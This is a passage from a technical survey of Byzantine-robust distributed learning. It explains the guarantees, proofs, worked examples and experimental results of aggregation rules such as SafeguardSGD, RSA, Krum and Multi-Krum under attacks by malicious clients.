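Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra rounds. They take two linear losses on the interval from −D to D, with slopes ε/D and −ε/D. Their minimisers lie at opposite ends, so an algorithm must tell the losses apart to get within ε of the minimum. Each honest client sees T noisy measurements of the slope, with standard deviation V. When the slopes are close relative to this noise, f Byzantine clients can invent measurements that make the two cases indistinguishable. To prevent this, $\varepsilon\sqrt T/(VD)$ must be at least of order f/n, so T must be at least of order $(f/n)^2V^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$.

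Together with the known limit for honest clients, this gives a lower bound of order $1/(\varepsilon^2n)+(f/n)^2/\varepsilon^2$ for convex losses. A similar argument with two parabolas gives $1/(\mu\varepsilon n)+(f/n)^2/(\mu\varepsilon)$ for strongly convex losses. The proofs assume that $f/n$ is below 0.1 and need only a single parameter. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm matches both bounds except for its first term, $1/\varepsilon$ or $1/\mu$, which a faster variant of gradient descent could reduce to its square root.

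### The step that needs convexity

The limits on A and B do not depend on the shape of the loss. They show that the inner products $\langle\nabla F(w_t),\,w_t-w^*\rangle$ are small on average. Convexity then turns this into a statement about the loss itself:

$$\langle\nabla F(w_t),\,w_t-w^*\rangle\ge F(w_t)-F(w^*)$$

The proof uses convexity again to show that the loss of the average model is at most the average of the models' losses. Only F has to be convex, not the losses on individual examples.

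For the non-convex loss $F(w)=(w^2-1)^2$ with $w^*=1$, the inequality fails at $w=-0.5$, where the left-hand side is −2.25 and the right-hand side is about 0.56. When the inequality fails, a small or even negative inner product is no evidence of how good the model is.

### Bounded noise and identical data

The theorem requires f < n/2, though the thresholds do not depend on f. It also requires every honest gradient to lie within V of the true gradient. Yin and colleagues make a weaker assumption for the coordinate-wise median, that the noise has bounded variance and skewness.

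The theorem also assumes i.i.d. data. With heterogeneous data, an honest client's record can grow like an attacker's, because its true gradient may differ from the average by a roughly constant vector. If that difference has length 1, the server in the example would exclude the client after about 1,739 rounds.

The lower bound also covers only i.i.d. data, as Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They prove that with heterogeneous data, methods built on a robust aggregation rule have an error floor proportional to the heterogeneity bound G, for both strongly convex and non-convex losses.

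### A failure on a neural network

Alistarh and colleagues report no experiments. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), co-written by all three inventors of the method, later tested it on ResNet-20, an image-recognition network with a non-convex loss. Four of the ten clients were Byzantine. They behaved honestly for most of the training, then used their whole error budget in one burst, sending their gradients multiplied by −5.

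The server did not catch the Byzantine clients during five consecutive *epochs*, or passes through the training data. If the burst of attacks began in the first 75 epochs, the network's weights diverged within one epoch. If it began after epoch 120, accuracy on ten classes fell within two epochs to 11%, close to random guessing, and never rose above 40% again.

Dong and colleagues' "convex" label is better supported for Byzantine SGD than for GeoMed, because Byzantine SGD did fail on a non-convex loss. However, the test may not have been fair to the original algorithm. A model that must stay within a distance D of its start can hardly diverge, so the tested version apparently left out that limit or set it very high. The burst still exposes a weakness in judging clients by their record over the whole of training. A client can save up its error budget and use it in one sudden push, and with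 a non-convex loss the model is not guaranteed to recover.

### SafeguardSGD: shorter records

Allen-Zhu and colleagues' method, SafeguardSGD, keeps two running sums of each client's gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. Each sum resets to zero when its window ends, so a client that deviates little in one window gains no extra allowance for the next. The server no longer needs the inner products in A.

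For each window, the server finds a client whose sum lies within a threshold of the sums of more than half of all clients. It excludes any client whose sum is more than twice that threshold from that client's sum. The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length. The server then averages the remaining clients' gradients, adds a little random noise and takes a step.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, bounded noise, f below n/2 and a smooth loss whose curvature also changes at a bounded rate. They prove that after

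$$T=\tilde O\left(\frac{(F(w_0)-\min F)\,d}{\varepsilon^4}\Big(\frac{f^2}{n^2}+\frac1n\Big)\right)$$

rounds, with high probability, at least a constant fraction of the models along the way satisfy

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla^2F(w)\succeq-\sqrt\varepsilon\,I$$

The condition on $\nabla^2F$, the matrix of second derivatives, means that the loss does not curve downward by more than √ε in any direction. It rules out clear saddle points and maxima. For example, the local maximum of $(w^2-1)^2$, where the second derivative is −4, fails this condition for any ε below 16. If the goal is only a small gradient, the factor d disappears, and the server needs only one record and no added noise.

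The server does not know the true gradient, so it cannot measure the harm Byzantine clients do, and the proof must bound that harm. Within a short window, the gradient changes roughly in proportion to how far the model moves. Byzantine clients contribute the sum of their earlier errors to that movement, and excluding clients by their record limits this sum. Near a saddle, the added noise pushes the model along the downward direction, and the proof shows that the remaining Byzantine errors are too small to keep it at the saddle. Leaving a saddle takes more rounds than reducing a large gradient, so the method uses two windows.

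### Tests on CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with windows of one and six epochs. Four of the ten clients were Byzantine, but only three in the Krum runs, because Krum cannot tolerate four of ten. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
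|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift hidden in the noise | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Gradients with reversed sign | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 70.9% |
| False labels | 92.4% | 83.1% | 31.9% | 83.5% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 74.4% | 29.4% | 79.3% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 28.7% |

In the hidden-shift attack, the Byzantine clients moved the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, too little to stand out in any single round. After 100 rounds, the sums of any two honest clients were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while the sums of an honest and a Byzantine client were at least 12.5 apart. SafeguardSGD excluded all four Byzantine clients within 150 rounds.

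Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the attack with the factor 0.6 against their own method. It stayed just below the thresholds, so the server caught none of the attackers. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 points on CIFAR-100, from 68.0% to 60.0%. With a factor of 0.7, the server caught some of the attackers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to 92.1%.

The table exaggerates the advantage of keeping records. The geometric median in these tests had to be one of the ten clients' vectors, and Krum always selects one, so both lost the benefit of averaging. SafeguardSGD caught no clients in the attacks that used false labels or old gradients, so its results there are those of the mean. Even against the attack that reversed signs, the plain mean of all ten gradients reached 81.4%, better than either the geometric median or Krum.

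### Clients that change sides

A client's record is useful only if its past behaviour helps predict its future behaviour. Memoryless rules such as Krum and the medians need only a limit on the number of Byzantine clients in each round, and those clients can change between rounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that resisting attacks hidden in the noise may require the set of Byzantine clients to stay fixed.

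They also tested a compromise in which the server readmits every client at the end of each long window. An honest client that malfunctioned for a few epochs can then contribute again, and clients may switch between honest and Byzantine behavior from one window to the next. Accuracy under the hidden-shift attack stayed high. Readmission does not help when clients switch within a window. *Data poisoning*, where an attacker corrupts some of a client's training examples, can cause even faster changes. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that the same client may then send both clean and contaminated gradients, depending on which examples it draws.

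## RSA (BRSA): a penalty on disagreement between models

RSA, short for Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation, uses the clients' models, whereas GeoMed and Byzantine SGD look for outliers among the clients' gradients. Each client trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends the copy to the server. Honest clients with different data have different gradients even at the best common model, but their copies of the model can still match. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the copies together, and they limit how far any one copy can move the server's model.

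### The penalised problem

Write $x_i$ for client i's model, $x_0$ for the server's model and r for a regulariser that the server applies, such as $\frac{\rho}{2}\|x_0\|^2$. The goal is to find the model $w^*$ that minimises $\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w)+r(w)$. Giving every honest client its own model changes nothing as long as all the models must be equal. RSA replaces that requirement with a penalty of strength λ:

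$$\min_{x_0,\,x_i}\;\sum_{i\in H}\Big(F_i(x_i)+\lambda\|x_i-x_0\|_1\Big)+r(x_0)$$

The ℓ1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The derivative of |a| is sign(a), which is 1 for positive a and −1 for negative a, and can take any value from −1 to 1 at a = 0. A gradient step for an honest client is therefore

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\big(g_i+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i-x_0)\big)$$

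where $g_i$ is the mini-batch gradient at the client's own model, and the sign function acts on each coordinate separately. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so it includes all n of them in its step:

$$x_0\leftarrow x_0-\eta\Big(\nabla r(x_0)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{sign}(x_0-x_i)\Big)$$

For a Byzantine client, $x_i$ is whatever vector it sent. Each sign lies between −1 and 1, so any client, honest or Byzantine, can move each coordinate of the server's model by at most ηλ per round.

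Suppose the server's value in one coordinate is 0.5, and seven clients send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. Six clients push the value up and one pushes it down, so it rises by 5ηλ, apart from the effect of the regulariser. The result would be the same if the last client sent −20 million. In one test, Li and colleagues used λ = 0.07 and a step size of $0.001/\sqrt t$ in round t, so a single client can move a coordinate by at most 0.00007 in the first round and by about 0.01 in total over 5,000 rounds.

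Without the regulariser, a coordinate of $x_0$ stops changing when it reaches the median of the clients' values, with as many clients above it as below it. RSA also works with other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, where the gradient of each client's penalty has length λ and $x_0$ stops changing at the geometric median of the models. GeoMed, by contrast, computes a full geometric median of the *gradients* in every round.

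### When the penalty makes the models agree

Li and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one, with every model equal to $w^*$, if λ is at least

$$\lambda_0=\max_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w^*)\|_\infty$$

This is the steepest slope at $w^*$ in any single coordinate, across all honest clients. If a client's loss slopes at $w^*$, minimizing that loss pulls the client's model away from $w^*$, and the penalty can hold the model in place only if λ is at least as large as the slope.

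For example, if two honest clients have losses $\frac12(x-1)^2$ and $\frac12(x+1)^2$, and the regulariser is $0.005x^2$, the best common model is 0. The two losses have slopes −1 and 1 there, so $\lambda_0=1$. With λ = 0.6, the clients' models settle at 0.4 and −0.4 instead.

The theorem does not assume i.i.d. data, but heterogeneity affects it through $\lambda_0$. If all honest clients have the same expected loss, each has the gradient $-\nabla r(w^*)/|H|$ at the minimiser, which is small when the regulariser is weak. But a client that holds only images of the digit 3 could lower its loss by making the model predict "3" more often, so its gradient at $w^*$ may be large.

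### The error floor and the choice of λ

The convergence theorem assumes that the honest clients' losses and the regulariser are all strongly convex and smooth, and that the mini-batch noise has bounded variance. With a step size that eventually falls as 1/t, and λ at least $\lambda_0$, the expected squared distance from $w^*$, summed over the server's and the honest clients' models, is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_1}{t}+c\,\lambda^2f^2d$$

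where $\Delta_1$ and c do not depend on t. The first term falls at the same rate as in ordinary SGD without attackers. The second is an error floor. In terms of distance rather than squared distance, it grows in proportion to λ and to the number of Byzantine clients.

The proof relies on the regulariser to limit the damage. Byzantine clients can push each coordinate of the server's model away from the solution with a combined force of at most λf. If p is the vector of these pushes and $x_0^*$ the server's solution, then for any ε > 0,

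$$2\langle p,\,x_0-x_0^*\rangle\le\varepsilon\|x_0-x_0^*\|^2+\frac{\lambda^2f^2d}{\varepsilon}$$

The strong convexity of r pulls the server's model back toward $x_0^*$ and cancels the term with $\|x_0-x_0^*\|^2$. For $r=\frac\rho2\|x_0\|^2$, this requires ε to be smaller than ρ. The other term becomes the error floor, which is higher when the regulariser is weaker.

The two results imply a trade-off in choosing λ. A value below $\lambda_0$ lets the honest models differ, which adds another error term, but a larger value gives every Byzantine client more influence. Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below $\lambda_0$, which gives up a little agreement for a lower error floor. The server has to tune λ because it cannot calculate $\lambda_0$, which depends on the unknown minimiser and the honest clients' data. In a test with eight Byzantine clients among 20, both very small and very large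 values of λ reduced accuracy after 5,000 rounds.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be informative. Li and colleagues used steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ in their experiments, because training with $1/t$ steps is sensitive to the initial step size. For these larger steps, their bound on the gap in the penalised loss has an error floor of more than $\lambda^2f^2d/(2\rho)$. In one of their tests, λ is 0.07, f is 8, ρ is 0.01 and d, the number of weights, is 7,840, so this floor is above 120,000. Setting all the weights to zero gives a total loss of only about 28 over the 12 honest clients. The test also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because only the server applies the regulariser, and softmax loss without one is convex but not strongly convex.

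### A hostile majority

The theorem has no condition such as f < n/2, so Dong and colleagues enter "N/A" for RSA. The lack of such a condition means little once attackers are in the majority, as a one-parameter example shows.

Suppose there are 20 clients, with λ = 0.07 and the regulariser $0.005x_0^2$. Every honest client has the loss $\frac12(x-1)^2$, so the best common model is almost exactly 1. The Byzantine clients always send a huge positive number.

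With nine Byzantine clients, the 11 honest ones can outweigh them, and all the honest models and the server's model settle together at about 1.06. With 11 Byzantine clients and nine honest ones, the attackers have a surplus of two pushes. The server's model comes to rest only when the slope of the regulariser balances them:

$$0.01\,x_0=0.07\times(11-9)=0.14,\qquad x_0=14$$

The error is finite, as the theorem guarantees, but the server's model is useless. The honest clients' own models stay at 1.07 because the penalty's pull on them is at most 0.07. RSA can therefore leave the clients with good models even after the server's model has failed.

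With steps of $0.001/\sqrt t$, the server's model would need about a billion rounds to get halfway to 14. The majority can do harm much sooner, since from the first round it controls which way every coordinate moves, except for the small effect of the regulariser. The version of RSA that Peng and colleagues tested has no regulariser at the server, so under this attack the server's model would drift forever.

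### Tests on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RSA with the ℓ1 norm on MNIST, using softmax regression and 20 clients, of which four or eight were Byzantine. Each honest client computed its gradients on mini-batches of 32 images. The comparison methods were GeoMed, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and ordinary SGD. In three tests, the clients received random, equal shares of the training images:

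| Byzantine message | λ with 4 and 8 attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in every coordinate | 0.07, 0.07 | RSA and GeoMed stayed close to attack-free SGD and beat Krum and the median |
| The true message times −4 | 0.07, 0.01 | RSA, GeoMed and the median performed similarly, with the median slightly worse; ordinary SGD failed |
| Random numbers with standard deviation 10,000 | 0.07, 0.07 | RSA and GeoMed performed similarly and beat Krum and the median; ordinary SGD failed |

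With no attackers, RSA and GeoMed again came close to ordinary SGD in accuracy and were much more accurate than Krum and the median, so the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly.

The attack with 100 in every coordinate is a weak test. Adding the same number to every weight raises the scores of all ten digits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so even ordinary SGD withstood the attack. Against RSA, the attackers also push every weight in the same direction by the same amount. Yet Li and colleagues used this attack to study the effect of λ and to compare norms and running times. They also changed λ from one attack to another, which a server could not do without knowing the attack in advance.

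The test with heterogeneous data is more informative. Each digit's images were split between two clients, and the Byzantine clients all copied the message of one honest client. With four Byzantine clients, the training data lacked two digits, so accuracy could reach only about 80%. Krum failed, and RSA did better than GeoMed and the median. With eight, the data lacked four digits, so accuracy could reach only about 60%. RSA came close to that limit, while GeoMed, Krum and the median all failed.

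The geometry of GeoMed helps explain its failure. With eight Byzantine clients, nine of the 20 clients send the same gradient. The geometric median equals that gradient unless the unit vectors from it toward the other 11 gradients add up to a vector longer than 9, which requires them to point in nearly the same direction. The model therefore learns mostly from a client that has seen only one digit. In RSA, the attackers copy a model instead of a gradient, and the penalty keeps that model close to the server's, so the same attack is milder. None of the tests used an attack designed specifically against RSA. For this test, λ was 0.5 instead of 0.07, which makes the factor λ² in the error floor about 51 times larger.

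Peng and colleagues later obtained a similar result with 30 clients, three for each digit. Six of the clients were Byzantine and copied an honest client, which left two digits with no honest data. RSA worked well, while Krum and the plain geometric median lost accuracy. Two of RSA's inventors, Tianyi Chen and Qing Ling, co-wrote the later paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

Li and colleagues also found that the ℓ1 and Euclidean versions of RSA reached similar accuracy. A version that penalises only the largest difference in any coordinate did worse, because it needs a much larger λ to keep the models close to each other. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* reports a clearer gap between the ℓ1 and Euclidean norms in Fed+, its penalty method for personalised models. In a test with ten clients, one of which was an outlier (not an attacker) with inverted MNIST images,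 logistic regression reached 91.5% accuracy with the Euclidean norm and 80.5% with the ℓ1 norm.

In a timing test of 5,000 rounds with eight Byzantine clients, GeoMed was the slowest method. RSA and the median took slightly longer than ordinary SGD but less time than Krum. The only step RSA adds to ordinary SGD is calculating signs, although published figures for its complexity differ. The test ran all the clients on one computer, so it did not measure communication over a real network.

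### Losses that are not convex

Li and colleagues' proof covers only strongly convex losses, so Zuo and colleagues' label for RSA is more exact than the "convex" of Dong and colleagues. A later analysis extends the method beyond convexity. Zhu and Ling (2022), in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, use the same ℓ1 penalty for losses that are *weakly convex*. A loss F is weakly convex if adding a large enough parabola makes it convex, that is, if

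$$F(w)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2$$

is convex for some κ > 0. For example, the second derivative of $(w^2-1)^2$ is never below −4, so κ = 4 is enough. Every L-smooth loss satisfies the condition with κ = L, including the loss of a neural network if it is smooth.

Zhu and Ling also assume that the gradients are bounded. *Gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, can enforce this for the clients. The assumption also applies to the regulariser, and the gradient of $\frac\rho2\|x_0\|^2$ is bounded only while the server's model stays in a bounded region.

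The size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress here, because the penalty has a kink wherever a client's value equals the server's. The slope of |x|, for example, is 1 or −1 however close x is to the minimum at 0. Zhu and Ling instead use the *Moreau envelope*, a smoothed version of the penalised loss h:

$$h_\beta(x)=\min_y\Big(h(y)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\|y-x\|^2\Big)$$

If β is small enough, a small gradient of the envelope at x means x is close to a nearly stationary point of h. Using the size of this gradient as the measure, they prove convergence for non-convex losses under Byzantine attack.

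Their method, DP-RSA, also protects the clients' data. Each client sends only the signs of $x_0-x_i$, and either flips some signs at random or adds random noise to the differences before taking their signs. This gives *differential privacy*, a formal limit on how much a message can reveal about the data behind it. In the analysis, the errors from the privacy noise and from the attackers add up instead of multiplying. Without the privacy noise, DP-RSA is ℓ1 RSA with each client sending one bit per parameter.

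Convergence to a stationary point of the penalised loss guarantees less than Li and colleagues' theorem, because the models may not agree there. Suppose two honest clients both have the loss $(x^2-1)^2$, and the regulariser is $0.005x_0^2$. The best common models are close to 1 and −1, and $\lambda_0$ is about 0.005. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times larger, one client can still settle at 0.93 and the other at −0.93, with the server's model between them at 0. This is a stationary point, but the server's model is at a local maximum of the clients' loss. λ would have to be above about 1.5 to rule out such a split. Starting all clients from the same model makes it less likely but doesn't exclude it.

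Fed+ analyses the penalty when every client follows the protocol. Its theorem shows that for smooth losses, convex or not, the gradients of the clients' penalised losses tend to zero, however much the clients' data differ. It gives a rate of 1/t only for convex losses.

The "convex" label therefore describes RSA's first proof, not a proven limit of the method. Experimental support for RSA on non-convex losses is much weaker, because Li and colleagues tested only softmax regression and Peng and colleagues left RSA out of their neural network comparison.

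## Krum and its refinement Bulyan

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in 2017, the same year as GeoMed. Unlike GeoMed, Byzantine SGD and RSA, Krum had a proof for non-convex losses from the start. Krum and GeoMed both compare the gradients that clients send in a single round, but GeoMed computes a new central point, while Krum uses one client's vector as the aggregate.

### Scoring each vector by its neighbours

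For each client i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors that lie closest to $g_i$. Call this set of neighbours $N_i$. The client's score is the sum of the squared distances to them:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|g_i-g_j\|^2$$

The vector with the lowest score wins, and ties go to the client with the smallest identifier.

In the seven-client example with f = 1, each vector has four neighbours. The squared distances from (1.0, 2.0) to the other honest vectors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09, and the four smallest add up to 0.20.

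| Client | Vector | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.20 |
| 4 | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0.9, 1.9) | 0.30 |
| 3 | (0.8, 2.2) | 0.33 |
| 6 | (1.0, 2.3) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.57 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | (-20, -41) | about 9,147 |

The first client wins, so Krum and the geometric median give the same answer here.

Krum can select a Byzantine client's vector. If the Byzantine client sends (0.95, 2.10) instead, its vector wins with a score of 0.11, against 0.13 for the first client's. The attack does little harm here because the winning vector is only 0.07 away from the honest mean. Krum's guarantee limits how far the selected vector can be from the true gradient, whoever sent it.

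### Why distant vectors do not count

A simpler rule would sum the squared distances to *all* the other vectors. It would select the vector nearest to the mean of all n, which two colluding clients can exploit. One shifts the mean far from the honest vectors, and the other sends a vector that lies exactly on the shifted mean. In the example, client 7 has moved the mean to (-2.0, -4.1). If an eighth client sends (-2.0, -4.1), the mean does not change, so that vector is at distance zero from it and is selected. Krum with f = 2 and n = 8 gives the same vector a score of about 183, because its four nearest neighbours are honest vectors far away. It still selects (1.0, 2.0), which has a score of 0.20.

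Another alternative is to find the subset of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more robust but reject it because the number of subsets grows exponentially. With 39 clients, nine of them Byzantine, there are about 212 million subsets to check. Krum only needs the distance between each pair of vectors.

The number of neighbours, n − f − 2, comes from the proof. Each vector ignores f + 1 of the others, which is one more than the number of Byzantine clients. An honest vector therefore ignores at least one other honest vector, and all its neighbours, including any Byzantine ones, are at least as close as that honest vector. The winner, for its part, has at most f Byzantine neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest. The proof needs at least one, which gives the requirement

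$$2f+2<n$$

With ten clients, Krum can tolerate three Byzantine ones, and with 100 it can tolerate 48. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this limit was the best possible. Allouah and colleagues show that it is not, by proving that a version of Krum that ignores only the f farthest vectors works whenever f is below n/2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes the same change with the same effect.

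### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues define a property of aggregation rules, prove that Krum has it, and then prove that training converges with any rule that has it.

Suppose that the honest vectors are independent draws of a random vector G whose mean is the true gradient g. The f Byzantine vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, a rule R is *(α, f)-Byzantine resilient* if it satisfies two conditions:

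1. $\langle\mathbb E R,\,g\rangle\ge(1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2>0$.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, $\mathbb E\|R\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products $\mathbb E\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb E\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}$ whose exponents add up to r.

Under the first condition, the average step reduces the loss if it is short enough. The second prevents attackers from making the aggregate vary wildly while its average stays correct. Ordinary SGD needs similar limits on its noise.

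Whether Krum meets the first condition depends on the noise. Let σ measure the noise per parameter, so that $\mathbb E\|G-g\|^2=d\sigma^2$. The length of one client's noise vector is then about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that

$$\|\mathbb E R-g\|\le c\,\sqrt d\,\sigma,\qquad c^2=2(n-f)+2f\cdot\frac{(f+1)(n-f-1)-1}{n-2f-2}$$

The proof is hardest when Krum selects a Byzantine vector, which can follow any distribution. That vector's score is no higher than any honest client's score. Distances between honest vectors limit an honest client's score, because each of its Byzantine neighbours is closer to it than some honest vector is. The honest clients' noise therefore limits how far the selected vector can be from its own honest neighbours.

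If $\|g\|$ is greater than $c\sqrt d\,\sigma$, the expected aggregate lies in a ball around $g$ that does not contain the origin. Krum is then (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with $\sin\alpha=c\sqrt d\,\sigma/\|g\|$. The theorem does not apply to smaller gradients.

With 100 clients, the multiple c takes these values:

| Byzantine clients f | c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 46.4 |
| 40 | 104 |
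| 48 | 346 |

With ten Byzantine clients, the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the noise in one client's gradient. Larger mini-batches help, because averaging over b examples divides the noise by √b. If the noise on a single example is as long as the gradient, each client must average over at least 431 examples. This number grows as the gradient shrinks during training, quadrupling each time the gradient halves.

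The multiple is partly an artefact of the proof, which adds up the possible errors of all n potential winners although only one of them wins. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether it could be made smaller. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues implies that it can, at least for their version of Krum. They bound the squared distance between the aggregate and the honest mean by

$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

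times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. For i.i.d. data, the square root of this factor can replace c. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, it is 2.6 instead of 20.8. It also depends only on the fraction f/n, whereas c grows in proportion to n when that fraction is fixed.

The resilience property assumes i.i.d. data, and Krum can do badly when the data isn't i.i.d. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured an average accuracy of 26–28% for Krum across several attacks when CIFAR-10 images were spread very unevenly over the clients.

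### Progress until the gradient is small

The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues does not assume a convex loss. It has five conditions:

1. The loss F is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
2. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with rates proportional to 1/t.
3. The honest gradients are right on average, and their moments grow no faster than the corresponding powers of the model's length.
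4. At every model w, $c\sqrt d\,\sigma(w)\le\|\nabla F(w)\|\sin\alpha$ for a fixed angle α below 90 degrees.
5. Far from the origin, the gradient does not vanish and points roughly outward, so that gradient steps lead back toward the origin.

The gradient then converges to zero with probability 1. Condition 5 keeps the model in a bounded region. Within that region, the first resilience condition ensures that round t reduces the loss on average by at least a constant times $\eta_t\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2$, up to an error of order $\eta_t^2$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The errors have a finite sum and the loss cannot fall below zero, so the total decrease is finite. Since the learning rates sum to infinity, the gradient cannot stay large.

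Condition 4 makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. It requires the noise to be zero at every stationary point. That can happen at a model that fits every training example exactly, but mini-batch noise usually remains. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem more modestly. The model reaches a region where

$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le c\,\sqrt d\,\sigma$$

and the loss is, in their words, "almost flat". Inside the region, Byzantine clients can use the noise as cover and influence which vector wins. The theorem says nothing about where the model goes from there, and training for longer does not shrink the region.

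The region can be large. For McMahan and colleagues' network with 199,210 parameters, √d is about 446. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, the theorem guarantees progress only while the gradient is longer than about 9,300σ. Using the smaller factor from Allouah and colleagues lowers this threshold to about 1,200σ.

The proof does not require the loss to be non-convex either, so Dong and colleagues' label, "convex, non-convex", is more accurate than Zuo and colleagues' "non-convex". However, the theorem does not cover every convex loss. Softmax regression without regularisation fails condition 5, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the loss unchanged, so no gradient brings the model back if it drifts in that direction. A penalty $\frac\rho2\|w\|^2$ fixes this if the examples are bounded, since its gradient points outward and eventually exceeds the gradient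 of the rest of the loss.

### Multi-Krum

Krum selects one client's gradient and discards the other n − 1. In a round without attackers, the mean of 100 gradients has one hundredth of the variance of a single gradient, while Krum's output is about as noisy as a single gradient.

Multi-Krum averages m vectors instead of returning one. In their first paper, Blanchard and colleagues choose these vectors by running Krum, removing the selected vector and running Krum again on the rest. This takes m runs and requires 2f + 2 < n − m. They also suggest computing the scores only once and averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores, but they had no proof for this version. Researchers now usually use *Multi-Krum* to mean this second version. In the example with m = n − f = 6, it averages only the six honest vectors and returns (1.0, 2.05).

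In the supplement to *AggregaThor*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) claim to prove that Multi-Krum is resilient. They also estimate that, when no client is Byzantine, its training speed relative to averaging is √(m/n). With 100 clients, this is 0.95 for m = 90, almost as fast as averaging, and 0.1 for m = 1, which is plain Krum.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, nevertheless describe their own proof for Multi-Krum as the first. That claim seems too strong, since *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* also has a robustness result for its adapted Multi-Krum. The contribution of Bareilles and colleagues is a more precise measure. Their robustness coefficient κ* is the smallest number for which

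$$\|R-\bar g_H\|^2\le\kappa^*\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g_H\|^2$$

holds for every set of n vectors and every choice of n − f of them as the honest set H, where $\bar g_H$ is the honest mean. For 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, their formulas give these ranges:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |

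Multi-Krum has a better guarantee than Krum, but the two ranges overlap, so they do not show which rule has the smaller coefficient in this case. When f is a small fraction of n, Multi-Krum's upper bound improves on Krum's only if m is more than about 17% of n.

The lower bounds come from simple one-parameter examples. In the example for Krum, 49 honest clients send 1, while 41 honest and ten Byzantine clients send 0. The honest mean is 0.54, but Krum returns 0 because the larger group has the lower scores. To change the result, the attackers only have to send the same value as the smaller group of honest clients, which makes that group the larger one.

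In one example for Multi-Krum, 10 honest clients send −1, another 80 honest clients send 0, and 10 Byzantine clients send a number just below 1. The server keeps the Byzantine values because they are slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, and it drops the 10 honest clients at −1. The aggregate is about 0.11, whereas the honest mean is about −0.11.

Practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, according to Bareilles and colleagues. They cite direct comparisons in four papers, including the published Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum is more robust and faster to train. That Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), added experiments to the theory. In one attack, Byzantine clients with a good estimate of the gradient sent the opposite vector, multiplied by a large factor. Averaging failed, but Krum withstood the attack. This is a fairly easy test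 for a distance-based rule, because the hostile vectors are far from all the honest ones.

### A large error in one coordinate

Two of Krum's inventors soon found a weakness in the rule. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that convergence is not enough, because an attacker can make training converge to a useless model.

Krum is vulnerable because it measures distance over all d parameters together. Suppose the honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation σ = 1 in each of 10,000 parameters. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2 × 10,000 = 20,000, since both contribute noise. A Byzantine client that knows the honest vectors sends their mean with 90 added to one parameter. Its squared distance from an honest vector is only about 10,000 + 90² = 18,100. The Byzantine vector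 is therefore closer to each honest vector than the honest vectors are to each other, so it has the lowest score and Krum selects it, even though its value in the attacked parameter is 90 standard deviations from the honest mean.

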